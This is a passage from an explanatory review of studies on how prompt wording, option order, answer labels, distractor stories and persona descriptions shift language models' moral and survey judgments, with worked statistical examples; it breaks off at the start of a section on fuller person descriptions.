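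Models that reason at length before answering were not much more stable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, and 19.4% of the models' verdicts flipped across the different instructions. QwQ-32B often reconsidered its answer while reasoning, yet it had the highest flip rate, at 22.9%. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the result may not hold for the more capable models of 2026.

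### Irrelevant stories before the question

A prompt can also contain material unrelated to the dilemma. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) drew on psychological experiments in which pleasant or unpleasant surroundings appeared to influence how people behave. They collected 30 short stories and 30 images with a positive, neutral or negative mood, such as a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, and left out extreme events like a death in the family, which could excuse someone from their usual duties. They placed the stories before questions from three collections of moral scenarios and tested the images on one of the collections.

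In MoralChoice, the researchers measured the probability that a model chooses an action that follows a moral rule over one that breaks it. In the clear-cut scenarios, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, negative stories lowered this probability by more than 30 percentage points on average in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. Mood explains only part of this large drop, because stories of every mood, including positive ones, lowered Llama's probability of following the rule. Across all the models, the largest drop relative to a neutral story was a little over 10 points. The stories averaged 941 characters, while each scenario had only a sentence of context and two options, so the extra text itself may have disrupted Llama's answers.

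The effect of mood is clearer in Qwen3 4B. Shaw and colleagues asked models whether everyday actions were wrong. Negative stories raised the probability that Qwen answered "it's wrong" by more than 20 points compared with no story and more than 15 compared with a neutral one. On longer posts from "Am I the Asshole", the effects were smaller and less consistent. With negative stories, the share of Gemma 3 4B's verdicts that blamed everyone was 7 points higher than with no story. The researchers tested images only on Gemma 3 4B and an image-reading version of Qwen3 4B, and in both, negative images had effects similar to those of negative stories but weaker.

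GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, was much harder to influence. Stories had no statistically significant effect on its judgments of everyday actions or Reddit posts. In MoralChoice, negative stories made it less likely to follow the rule in the clear-cut scenarios but had no significant effect in the ambiguous ones. The shifts of 20 or 30 points occurred in the other three models, which have only 3 or 4 billion parameters.

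## Option order, answer labels and forced choice

Many of the studies described so far gave the model a list of options, usually labelled with letters or numbers. The order and labels have no bearing on the question, but a model may still favour the first option or the letter A, and this bias then looks like a moral view in the results.

### How a preference for a letter looks like an opinion

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether to divert a runaway tram, always listing "A. Divert it" above "B. Do nothing", and the model picks A in 80% of its replies whatever A stands for. The researcher will record 80% support for diverting the tram, but would record 20% if "Do nothing" were option A. Averaging the two orders gives 50%, the right result for a model with no preference between the two actions.

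A model can also have a real preference and an order bias at the same time. If it diverts the tram 90% of the time when that option comes first and 60% when it comes second, its average support for diverting is 75%. The option-order effect is half the gap between the two figures, or 15 points. Huang used the same subtraction to find the effect of printing "yes" before "no".

Averaging the two orders removes the advantage of either position, but it can also shrink a real preference. If support is 99% in one order and 5% in the other, the average is 52%, which looks like indifference. If the bias adds to the model's stance before the stance becomes a probability, as in Huang's formula, researchers should average the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], instead of the percentages. Here the log-odds are 4.6 and −2.9, and their average of 0.83 corresponds to 70% support. An average near 50% can therefore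 come from a model with no preference or from one with a moderate preference and a larger order bias, so researchers should also report the figures for each order.

Reversing a list of options usually changes an option's letter along with its position, so it can't show which of the two matters. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) found that models tended to choose the letter A even when the option labelled A wasn't first. Their paper is an early source of the criticism that surveys of models reflect the order and labelling of the options as much as the model. They put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey to 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They compared how often each model chose A across different orders with the rate expected of an unbiased model, which is half with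 two options and a quarter with four. Every model had a substantial bias, and the smaller ones tended to give the same answer throughout.

They then averaged each model's answers over the possible orders. For models trained only to predict text, the averaged answers were almost evenly spread over the options on every question. A model that chose by letter and ignored the text of the options would give the same result. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but their answers were still closer to an even spread than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the census, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

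These questions ask about things like the respondent's sex or health insurance. A model has no true answer to them, so an even spread of answers is reasonable and doesn't show that models lack consistent answers to moral questions. The result does show how much apparent structure in survey answers can come from the option letters alone.

### Self-driving cars and the label "Case 1"

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, looked for the same problem in moral dilemmas. They repeated a 2024 experiment in which Kazuhiro Takemoto gave Moral Machine scenarios to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Each prompt described two outcomes as "Case 1" and "Case 2" and asked which was better. Takemoto reported that most of the models, like people, preferred to spare humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. With the same prompt and 50,000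 scenarios, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave nearly the same scores as in Takemoto's experiment.

When Oh and Demberg then changed only the presentation, replacing the labels with "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 either gave no valid answer or chose (B) almost every time, and nearly all its apparent moral preferences reversed.

A model that always chooses (B) should show no preference, provided that each kind of person appears under (B) half the time. Oh and Demberg found that Takemoto's program had not balanced the scenarios in this way. Where a larger group faced a smaller one, choosing "Case 1" spared the larger group 6,256 times and the smaller group 2,086 times. The table uses their counts to show the scores a model would get if it always answered "Case 1". As before, a score is the difference between the shares of choices that spare each side.

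| Positive score means sparing | Takemoto's scenarios | Rebalanced scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| More people | +0.50 | −0.02 |
| Humans over pets | −0.51 | +0.01 |
| The young | −0.51 | 0.00 |
| People of high status | +0.50 | −0.01 |
| The fit | +0.49 | −0.02 |
| Women | −0.49 | −0.01 |

A model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to favour large groups, pets, the old, the rich, the fit and men, and it would seem to have the opposite preferences if it always answered "Case 2".

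However, the imbalance can't explain all of Llama 2's original scores. With Takemoto's prompt, Llama 2 chose "Case 1" in 53% of its valid answers. If it had done so regardless of content, its scores on these six dimensions would have been only about 0.03 from zero, so any larger score in the original run must have another cause. The imbalance matters much more when the model gives one label in nearly all its answers, as happened with (A) and (B).

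Oh and Demberg rebuilt the scenarios so that each kind of person appeared equally often under both labels, and tested more models. One version of OLMo, an open model, chose "Case 2" 99% of the time, and its scores on most dimensions were now near zero, as they should be for a model that almost always picks the same label. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still had preferences on several dimensions, but many of these differed substantially from those Takemoto had reported.

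They also checked whether individual answers stayed the same when the prompt format changed. They used eight formats, each with both sets of labels, for 16 prompts in total. One format swapped the labels but not the descriptions, so the list began with "Case 2". Another swapped the descriptions but not the labels. Others changed the separators between parts of the prompt, turned an instruction into a question, or told the model never to begin its reply with "I". For three of these prompts, the table gives the share of valid answers that differed from those to the original prompt. It also gives the share of scenarios with the same answer in all 16.

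| Model | (A) and (B) as labels | Labels swapped | Descriptions swapped | Same answer in all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 65% | 52% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 10% | 78% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 39% | 43% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 37% | 19% | 12.6% |

Mistral's results fit a preference for a position in the list better than the preference for a particular label that Oh and Demberg infer. Swapping the labels left each description in its place and hardly changed Mistral's answers, while swapping the descriptions changed most of them, compared with the half that pure guessing would change. A preference for a label would have changed many answers in both swapped formats.

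Oh and Demberg conclude from these results that earlier findings about models' moral judgments cannot be upheld, because the answers depend mainly on surface features such as labels. The evidence is strong for the small models but weaker for the large ones. Oh and Demberg tested the reformatted prompts only on open models, which excluded GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of the four models in Takemoto's paper.

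Requiring 16 identical answers is also a strict test. On average, a reformatted prompt changed 21% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers. If those changes had been spread randomly across scenarios, only about 2% of scenarios would have kept the same answer throughout. The actual share was 12.6%, so the model's answers are stable on some scenarios and easily changed on others. It was most consistent about sparing more lives and sparing humans over pets. One format, which printed (B) before (A), changed 52% of its answers, and Oh and Demberg suspect that models rarely see such lists in training. Some changes may also be due to chance, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.6 and the comparison doesn't include a second run of the original prompt.

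The large model, Llama 3.1 70B, could do the task. When people died in one case and lived in the other, it nearly always chose the case where they lived.

### Reversing a rating scale

A questionnaire with a numerical scale has a similar weakness, because a model may favour high or low digits. Suppose a model would rate an item 4 on a scale from 1 to 6 without any such bias, but a bias towards high digits adds half a point, so it answers 4.5. If the scale is reversed, with 1 as the strongest rating, the unbiased rating becomes 3 and the model answers 3.5. Converted back to the original scale (7 minus the answer), this is also 3.5. The average of 4.5 and 3.5 is 4, so the bias cancels out.

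In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) applied this method to six open models and compared them with 1,282 Norwegian respondents. They used the squared Mahalanobis distance to measure how far each model's five foundation scores were from the Norwegian average. This measure gives more weight to gaps in directions where people differ little. With five scores, the average respondent's own squared distance is about 5.

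Reversing which end of the scale meant "strongly agree" reduced the distance from 5.42 to 2.80 for Google's Gemma 4 and from 8.98 to 4.42 for Qwen3-14B. Gemma 4 was therefore about as far from the average as a typical Norwegian on the original scale, but much closer than most on the reversed one. Andersen and Dichas take the mean of the two results because they can't tell which is closer to the model's actual profile. They claim only that the mean doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice, not that it is closer to the truth. They acknowledge that it is the wrong centre if the bias isn't equally strong in both directions.

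The averaged profiles had distances of 3.65 and 6.26, which can be used to calculate how far the scores moved. The squared distance of a midpoint equals the average of the two endpoints' squared distances minus a quarter of the squared distance between them. For both models, this puts the forward and reversed profiles about 1.8 apart. Two randomly chosen Norwegians would be about 10 apart on average. The shift was moderate, but it was towards the human average, so it halved the apparent difference between the models and people.

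Averaging gives a misleading result if the model's answers don't depend on the items. A model that always answers 5 scores 5 on the ordinary scale and 2 on the reversed one, for an average of 3.5. That is within the range of the Norwegian respondents' item averages, 3.3 to 4.5. Andersen and Dichas therefore included the questionnaire's two control items, one of which attentive people rate low and the other high. They required each model to at least match the Norwegian respondents' pass rate of 92.2%.

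Three of the six models failed on the ordinary scale, although their average scores looked close to human ones. A fourth, Qwen3-8B, had a 99% chance of passing on the ordinary scale but only about 30% on the reversed one, which suggests that it followed the digits rather than their meanings. Only Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B passed on both scales.

The researchers also tried putting the whole questionnaire in one prompt instead of asking one item at a time. Only Gemma 4 produced readable answers on both the ordinary scale (27 of the 32 items) and the reversed one (19 items). They left this format out of their results, so the study can't show whether seeing the items together changes a model's scores.

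### Forced choice and free answers

Oh and Demberg excluded a larger Llama 2 model because it answered most dilemmas by saying it couldn't choose. Studies that count only valid answers can end up excluding such models unless the prompt pushes them to choose. Röttger and colleagues examined how such prompts affect answers on the Political Compass Test. They found 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to force a choice.

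Without such a prompt, four of the ten models tested never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave one only 76% of the time. Two of the researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. Of these, 95 stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion, and 63 presented arguments for both sides.

Demanding an answer worked better on some models than others. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 81% of the time when prompts insisted on a choice, including versions that said the user would otherwise lose their job. GPT-4 still gave almost none, and Llama 2 answered when plainly instructed to but stopped when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. The wording of the demand therefore determines which models seem to have a political position.

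The researchers then gave the two most compliant models, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, ten versions of the opening question that differed by a few words. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" on the statement, but disagreed when asked for its "view". Rewording the question reversed GPT-3.5's answer on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral's on 14. For each model, two of the ten wordings produced positions about 3 points apart on the compass.

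By comparison, a typical synthetic persona in Bernardelle and colleagues' study was 0.8 to 1.6 points from its model's average position. The comparison is rough because it sets two widely separated wordings against a typical persona, and because Röttger and colleagues used a temperature of zero, which can exaggerate small shifts.

Finally, they asked the models to write their opinion freely, for example as a blog post, while still taking a clear stance. GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 propositions under most multiple-choice wordings but disagreed with them under most free-text ones, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model went from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition. Most of the reversals that affected the economic score moved it to the right, and most of those affecting the social score moved it towards libertarian views. Free answers weren't fully stable either, since GPT-3.5 still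 contradicted itself on 13 propositions and Mistral on 10.

Every reversal went the same way, so the multiple-choice format itself probably encouraged agreement. The models may have preferred late options, since the two "agree" options came last, or they may have preferred to agree with statements. Röttger and colleagues never changed the option order, so they can't separate the two. Later evidence makes a preference for late options plausible. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) reports that when Rupprecht and colleagues put World Values Survey questions to 18 models, almost all consistently favoured options near the end. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found a preference for A, usually the top option, so no single correction can suit every model.

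### Question order and swapped labels

Kang studied question order rather than option order. In 1997, Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. When asked about Clinton first, 50% said he was honest, compared with 57% when asked about him second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%. But the share who gave different answers about the two men was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%. Other researchers found that this pattern, called the QQ equality, holds approximately in 72 sets of survey data.

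Kang's July 2026 audit tested whether one small model, Qwen3-4B, also satisfies the equality. It used 18 pairs of questions and counted a pair as failing if the two shares differed by more than 2 percentage points. Thirteen pairs failed. Kang also swapped the answers that A and B stood for in 13 of the 18 pairs, and the verdict changed in four.

In one pair, the share of differing answers was 56 percentage points lower in one question order than in the other under the first labelling, but 92 points higher under the second. Averaging the two labellings gives a difference of 18 points, which describes neither. Averages can hide flips this large because the model was nearly certain of most answers, so a change of label could reverse an answer completely. In 17 of the 18 pairs, it gave one answer a probability above 99% at more than half of the points where Kang measured it. This was still true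 of seven of the eight pairs tested when the model was asked to answer as a survey respondent.

A pair of questions could pass the test even when their order affected the answers. In one such pair, the model always answered "no" to both questions in one order. In the other order, it answered "yes" to both 39% of the time on average (68% under one labelling and 9% under the other). Kang tested a single model with 4 billion parameters, and larger models may be steadier, as Llama 3.1 70B was in Oh and Demberg's tests.

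### Why overall scores can hold while answers flip

Santurkar and colleagues, by contrast, repeated their analysis of poll questions with the answer options in different orders and report that their results held. Their main score measures how similar a model's answers are to those of Americans as a whole or of a demographic group, averaged over all the questions, so it can stay the same even if every answer changes.

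Suppose people split 60 to 40 on each of two questions with two options, and a model always picks the first option. The first option is the majority's answer on one question and the minority's on the other. With two options, the similarity is 1 minus the gap between the model's share and the human share for either option, so the model scores 0.6 on one question and 0.4 on the other, for an average of 0.5. Reversing both lists changes both of the model's answers and swaps the two scores, but the average is still 0.5. Over hundreds of questions, an order bias will push the model towards the majority on some and away from it on others, so much of its effect on the average score cancels.

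Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues identified another reason why the results for demographic groups might survive reordering. On the same polls, models seemed most similar to the groups whose answers were spread most evenly across the options, regardless of how the models were trained. Santurkar and colleagues had found that models without instruction training were closest to lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans, the groups with the most evenly spread answers within income, ideology and religion. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models represented poorly, had the least evenly spread answers within age and marital status. Reordering the options doesn't change how evenly a group's answers are spread, so the ranking of groups can stay the same even if the model's answers reflect no opinion.

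Differences between models mostly disappeared in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' data once they averaged over the answer orders. The researchers suggest that order and label biases could also explain Santurkar and colleagues' finding that training on human feedback moves models towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups. Their evidence is three Llama models that departed from the usual pattern before this adjustment. Santurkar and colleagues didn't test those three models, and their own reordering check covered the models on which their finding rests.

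## Whether a persona's effect survives a change of prompt

Most of the persona studies described so far used one wording for their questions, and most of the studies of wording and option order assigned no persona. Researchers have to vary persona and prompt in the same experiment to find an interaction like the one in the invented example, where persona A approved more often than persona B under one wording and less often under the other. A few teams have done so, but mostly with opinion polls, offensive comments or shopping, which involve moral judgment only in part.

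### Rephrasing the instruction that introduces the persona

Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*. They had 17 models label texts from seven datasets for toxicity, hate speech, stance or sentiment, with and without a profile giving a person's gender, race, age, education and political affiliation. For two of the best models, they also varied the instruction. In the original, they asked the model how a person with that profile would rate the text. In a paraphrase, they told it to imagine being that person. In a minimal version, they listed the attributes above the text without the instruction. The table averages their results over the seven datasets.

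| Change to the prompt | Labels changed, InstructGPT | Labels changed, OPT-IML |
|---|---|---|
| Profile added | 15% | 14% |
| Instruction paraphrased, profile in both prompts | 8% | 15% |
| Instruction paraphrased, no profile in either | 9% | 13% |
| Instruction dropped, profile in both prompts | 20% | 37% |
| Instruction dropped, no profile in either | 26% | 45% |

The figures in the top row are somewhat too high, because they use whichever version of the profile (one attribute or all five) changed the most labels in each dataset. Even so, paraphrasing the instruction changed about as many of OPT-IML's labels as adding a profile did, and about half as many of InstructGPT's.

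Beck and colleagues conclude that the profile accounts for only part of the changes in the models' labels. They didn't measure how much of the change came from the profile and how much from the prompt format, so we can't conclude from their data that format caused most of the changes usually credited to demographics. The table also counts changed labels, which are not the same as persona effects. A paraphrase that made every persona rate texts as more toxic would change many labels but not the differences between personas.

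Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, sampled 47 earlier papers and found that persona prompts vary in two main ways. The first is how the model takes on the role, which can be directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or through an interview in which the persona has already answered questions about herself. The second is how the prompt signals the demographics, which can be with a name such as "Ms. Hernandez", a plain description, or category labels such as "a person of gender 'female'". Combining these gives nine types of prompt, and they wrote each type in two phrasings.

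One study tested five open models on 100 Pew poll questions collected by Santurkar and colleagues, and compared the answers with those of real Americans of the same race or ethnicity and gender. It also had the models write self-descriptions as each persona. Prompts that used an interview format and prompts that used names produced fewer stereotypes and answers closer to those of the real groups. They also reduced the differences in how well the models imitated each group, so the effect of a persona's race or gender depended on how the prompt was phrased.

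A name may work better than a label because it triggers fewer stereotypes, as Lutz and colleagues expected. But a name is also a weaker cue. A model that hardly reacted to "Ms. Hernandez" would stay near its default leaning, so its answers would also look less stereotyped. They could even be closer to the group's real answers than a caricature.

### Role-play, personalisation and prediction

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to mention a country in a prompt: as a fact about the user ("I am from Kenya"), as a role for the model to play ("Answer as if you are from Kenya"), and as part of a prediction task ("How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?"). They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, for 13 countries and in seven languages, and measured how far each answer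 was from the distribution of answers in that country, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

Without any mention of a country, the models' answers to the English questions differed from the human answers by 0.31 to 0.37. The table shows how much closer each instruction brought them.

| Model | Fact about the user | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
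| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

The prediction prompt worked best for three of the four models. For GPT-5.4, it removed about a fifth of the original distance from the human answers, more than twice as much as role-play. It also moved every model's answers furthest from the English baseline, whether or not that brought them closer to the human answers. Claude's answers moved further under role-play and prediction than when the country described the user, but came no closer to the human answers.

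The benefit depended on the country. GPT-5.4's predictions moved closer to the human answers by 0.010 for Great Britain, 0.025 for the United States and an average of 0.114 for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. Qwen's predictions for Great Britain, Canada and the United States were further from the human answers than its default predictions. Predictions improved most on questions about religion, and improved little or got worse on questions about trust in institutions. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that the models have learned the large, familiar contrasts between countries but not the finer ones.

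The study's design limits these conclusions. It used a single wording for each kind of instruction, so it can't separate the effect of asking for a prediction from the effect of those particular words. It collected one response for each combination of model, instruction, country and question (21,008 in total), so there are no repeats to show how much of a shift is chance. It also had no prompt that asked for a prediction about a person without naming a country, so some of the shift may come from the request to predict rather than the country.

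All the prompts, including those asking for a prediction, ended by telling an unsure model to pick the option that "best matches your view". That contradicts the request to predict someone else's answer, so the prediction prompts might have done better without it.

### How well old persona effects predict new ones

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether persona effects carry over, in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* They varied 57 attributes, from age, country and religious belief to risk tolerance and sleep quality. Each prompt stated one attribute and asked the model to choose between A and B. The 226 questions covered opinions, everyday decisions and whether someone's conduct was acceptable. They tested open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

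Zhou and colleagues measured each persona effect as a difference in log-odds. If a persona who accepts risk chooses A 73% of the time and a cautious one 50%, their log-odds are 1.0 and 0, so the effect is 1.0. The researchers then rewrote the prompt, which had described the persona in the second person ("You accept moderate risk") and asked "Which option would you choose?" The new version described the respondent in the third person and asked for "the respondent's selection".

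The researchers compared the two sets of effects using multipliers, which they call gains. If a change in religious belief moves the log-odds by 0.5 under the old wording and 1.0 under the new one, its gain is 2. If all attributes shared one gain, the new wording would make the model react more or less strongly to every persona without changing which attributes matter most. Separate gains allow the wording to strengthen one attribute's effect and weaken another's.

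The table shows how well the old effects predicted the new ones on 45 questions that Zhou and colleagues had not used to estimate the gains. A score of 100% means perfect prediction, and 0% means doing no better than assuming that personas have no effect.

| Model | Old effects unchanged | One common gain | Separate gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 68.5% | 71.5% | 74.9% |
| OLMo-3 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 75.0% |
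| Qwen2.5 | 73.0% | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3 | 27.9% | 81.0% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 75.1% | 76.2% | 77.9% |
| Tülu 3 | 80.6% | 81.6% | 83.9% |

Much of each persona's effect survived the rewording. In five of the six models, the effects under the original wording predicted those under the new wording with a score of roughly 70% to 80%. In Qwen3, the new wording mainly changed the strength of all the effects together, and multiplying them by one common factor corrected most of the mismatch.

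The errors are still large compared with the effects. Because the score uses squared errors, a score of 75% means the typical error is half the size of the typical effect. Separate gains improved the prediction by only 2 to 5 points over a common gain, and the improvement was statistically significant in four of the six models. The remaining error must come from changes that differ from question to question, because Zhou and colleagues read the log-odds directly from the models, which rules out sampling noise.

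The researchers also changed the four worked examples before each question while keeping the wording the same. Persona effects measured with the original examples predicted those measured with the new ones with scores of 70% to 83%. So for most models, changing the examples altered persona effects about as much as changing the wording did.

### Why a correlation of 0.98 can mislead

In most of the study, Zhou and colleagues compared each model before and after post-training to estimate a gain for each persona effect, meaning how much training had strengthened or weakened it. They then tested whether gains estimated with one set of prompts still described the effect of training when the prompt changed.

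After rewording, newly measured gains predicted the effects better than the old pattern of gains in all six pairs of models, by 0.8 to 3.9 points, even though the old pattern could be scaled up or down as a whole. This is the study's main evidence that researchers have to measure gains again after rewording, but it depends on a strict way of reusing the old pattern. When Zhou and colleagues let the average gain and the differences between attributes adjust separately, new gains still predicted the effects better in all six pairs, but the improvement was significant in only three.

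Gains carried over better under other changes. When only the examples changed, new gains were significantly better than the scaled old pattern in only one pair, OLMo-3. In a separate test with 16 attributes and personas from five countries, gains estimated in one country worked almost as well in another as newly estimated ones. The transferred gains beat a common gain by 0.7 to 2.6 points, and the new ones beat it by 0.8 to 2.7.

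When both wording and examples changed, the old and new raw gains had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, so a researcher who compared only these gains might not have noticed any problem. Once Zhou and colleagues subtracted the averages, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63.

A version of their own example shows why. Suppose two attributes have gains of 1.1 and 0.9 under the old prompt, and 0.9 and 1.1 under the new one. The raw correlation is

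(1.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1.1) / (1.1² + 0.9²) = 0.98

because all four numbers are close to 1. Subtracting the average of 1 leaves +0.1 and −0.1 under the old prompt, and −0.1 and +0.1 under the new one. The correlation is now −1, since the attribute that used to matter more now matters less. Reusing the old pattern here, even with the best overall scaling, gives about four times the squared error of ignoring the differences between attributes.

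Estimating the gains again takes a lot of data. With eight questions per attribute, the new estimates were too noisy and did worse than the scaled old pattern in every setting. They overtook it at 16 to 32 questions in 11 of 12 settings. Sixteen questions per attribute require about 9,200 prompts for a pair of models.

### Option order and the role the model takes

Only an order bias that differs between personas can distort a persona effect measured in log-odds. If listing an option first adds 0.5 to its log-odds for every persona, the 0.5 disappears when the researcher subtracts one persona's log-odds from another's. Zhou and colleagues swapped the options and found correlations of 0.71 to 0.94 between the effects under the two orders. Depending on the model, 3% to 15% of the effects' total squared size differed between orders. The persona effects in these models are therefore less sensitive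 to option order than the answers of the small models that Oh and Demberg tested. Oh and Demberg's result is compatible with this because it concerns the answers themselves rather than differences between personas.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the pattern breaks because the model's role changes. They compared gains taken from prompts with the same role (answering as the persona, or predicting the persona's answer) with gains taken from prompts with the other role, using six prompt templates and two models, OLMo-3 and Tülu 3. Matching the role did not help, and in OLMo-3 it made predictions slightly worse. Role-play and prediction may therefore differ mainly in how strongly the model reacts to a persona. That would also fit Wedgwood and colleagues' finding that answers moved further when models predicted the persona's answer than when they role-played, although they tested much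 larger models on different questions.

A persona's effect can survive a change of prompt and still not match how people differ. In a separate comparison with US survey data, models got the direction of differences between human groups right only 57% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two halves of the human respondents agreed on the direction 95% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues used constructed questions, few of them moral dilemmas, and tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters. Their new wording also switched from the second person to the third and renamed the parts of the prompt, so paraphrasing a single sentence might disrupt a persona's effect less.

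### A trait that keeps its order

The best evidence for stable persona effects comes from Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' ADHD personas, whose scores depended far more on the persona than on the format of the prompt. But the format still changed how far apart some personas scored. On the 36-point scale, the average gap between the personas with moderate and severe symptoms was 7.1 points when the prompts were written in sentences and 15.0 points when they gave traits as ratings, though the order of the personas stayed the same.

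A researcher would reach the same conclusion with either format about which simulated patient has worse symptoms, but not about how much worse. Even this degree of stability may not extend to demographic personas, whose descriptions reveal much less about the answers.

### Significance tests when paraphrases disagree

Researchers often test many personas and treat each as an independent respondent. Helm and Priebe (2026) showed in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* that this can produce false discoveries. They created 100 shopper personas, each with an age, gender, occupation, income and marital status, and asked ten models whether each shopper would be interested in a product after reading a customer's one-line message about it. They wrote 50 paraphrases of "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers", split them in half and compared the halves as if they advertised different products.

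Both halves describe sneakers, so a sound test at the 5% level should report a difference about 5% of the time. Helm and Priebe used the sign test, which counts how many personas prefer each message and checks whether the split is more lopsided than coin flips would produce. With 50 personas, it reported a difference in 31% to 72% of runs, depending on the model and the number of paraphrases and repeats. This excludes one model that always answered "yes".

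The test fails because a paraphrase tends to push many personas in the same direction. If the wording "I'm looking to purchase some new trainers" makes most shopper personas less interested, 50 personas given that wording don't provide 50 independent pieces of evidence. Helm and Priebe estimated that between 9% and 48% of the variation caused by paraphrasing was shared by all personas.

Their solution is to make the paraphrase the unit of evidence. The researcher pairs each paraphrase of one message with a paraphrase of the other, averages the answers to each over all personas, and calculates the difference. If the messages are equivalent, each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. The researcher therefore flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. With 50 personas, this permutation test gave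 a false positive in 2% to 8% of runs.

Helm and Priebe advise using a limited budget for more paraphrases rather than more personas or repeats. In Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model, with 50 personas, the chance of detecting a difference between sneakers and boots was 49% with 5 paraphrases and 20 repeats, and 100% with 20 paraphrases and 5 repeats. With 5 paraphrases and 5 repeats, increasing the number of personas from 10 to 50 raised that chance only from 47% to 49%.

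Part of the advantage of 20 paraphrases over five comes from how the test works. Five differences allow only 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs. Even if all five differences have the same sign, reversing every sign gives an equally extreme result, so the exact p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 6.25%, and an exact test at the 5% level can never detect an effect. Helm and Priebe's detections with five paraphrases probably arise because they estimated the p-value from random sign flips. An exact test needs at least six paraphrases, which allow a p-value as low as 3.1%.

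The same reasoning applies to comparing two personas on a moral question. The researcher would calculate the difference between the personas under each paraphrase and flip the signs of those differences. A study with one wording per item, like Costa and colleagues', has only one paraphrase for this test, and adding repeats or characters would not make up for that.

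## Whether more detailed descriptions of a person help

Many persona prompts give little more than age, sex, country and income. Such a short description may not convey a person's values, which would explain why persona effects are small, and a model given more detail might judge more like that person. Some evidence supports the first point. Hu and Collier found that raters' attributes explain little of the variation in their ratings. Fröhling and colleagues cite a study by Hwang and colleagues in which agreement among people with the same basic demographics was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

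In a well-known study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built simulated respondents from the self-reports of about 1,000 people, including two-hour interviews. According to *Item-Mean Surrogates*, the simulations matched the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Fröhling and colleagues report that performance dropped significantly when the simulations were based only on age, gender, race and political ideology.

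### High accuracy without knowing the person

A model can predict individuals' answers accurately from the typical answer to a question, without using any information about each person. Suppose 100 people answer a question on a five-point scale, with 60 choosing 4, 20 choosing 3 and 20 choosing 5. Predicting 4 for everyone gives an average error of 0.4 points, a tenth of the scale's four-point range, which counts as 90% accuracy. A simulation that reproduced the human spread exactly but assigned the answers to people at random would score 84% on average. A model can therefore score higher on this measure by giving everyone the average answer than by reproducing the variation in people's answers.

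*Item-Mean Surrogates* tested how much of the reported accuracy comes from this. Its baseline predicts each person's answer to a question as the average of other participants' answers (the item mean), using no information about the person. The paper compared this baseline with models' predictions on four public datasets.

| Dataset | Subject of the questions | Model | Model's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy |
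|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | 18 behavioural studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | mixed, some on public policy | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| American National Election Studies | party, ideology, political interest, patriotism | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| SocSci210 | 40 social science studies | a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The baseline was more accurate in every row. It can't predict answers to new questions, because it needs human answers to the same question, but it shows that accuracy in the seventies is possible without any information about the individual. On Twin-2K-500, the baseline reached 92.6% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers, and the model reached 89.0%. Park and colleagues did not report such a baseline, so their 85% doesn't show how much the interviews improved the model's predictions. The model's lower accuracy with demographics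 alone suggests that the interviews helped.

### What a fuller description adds

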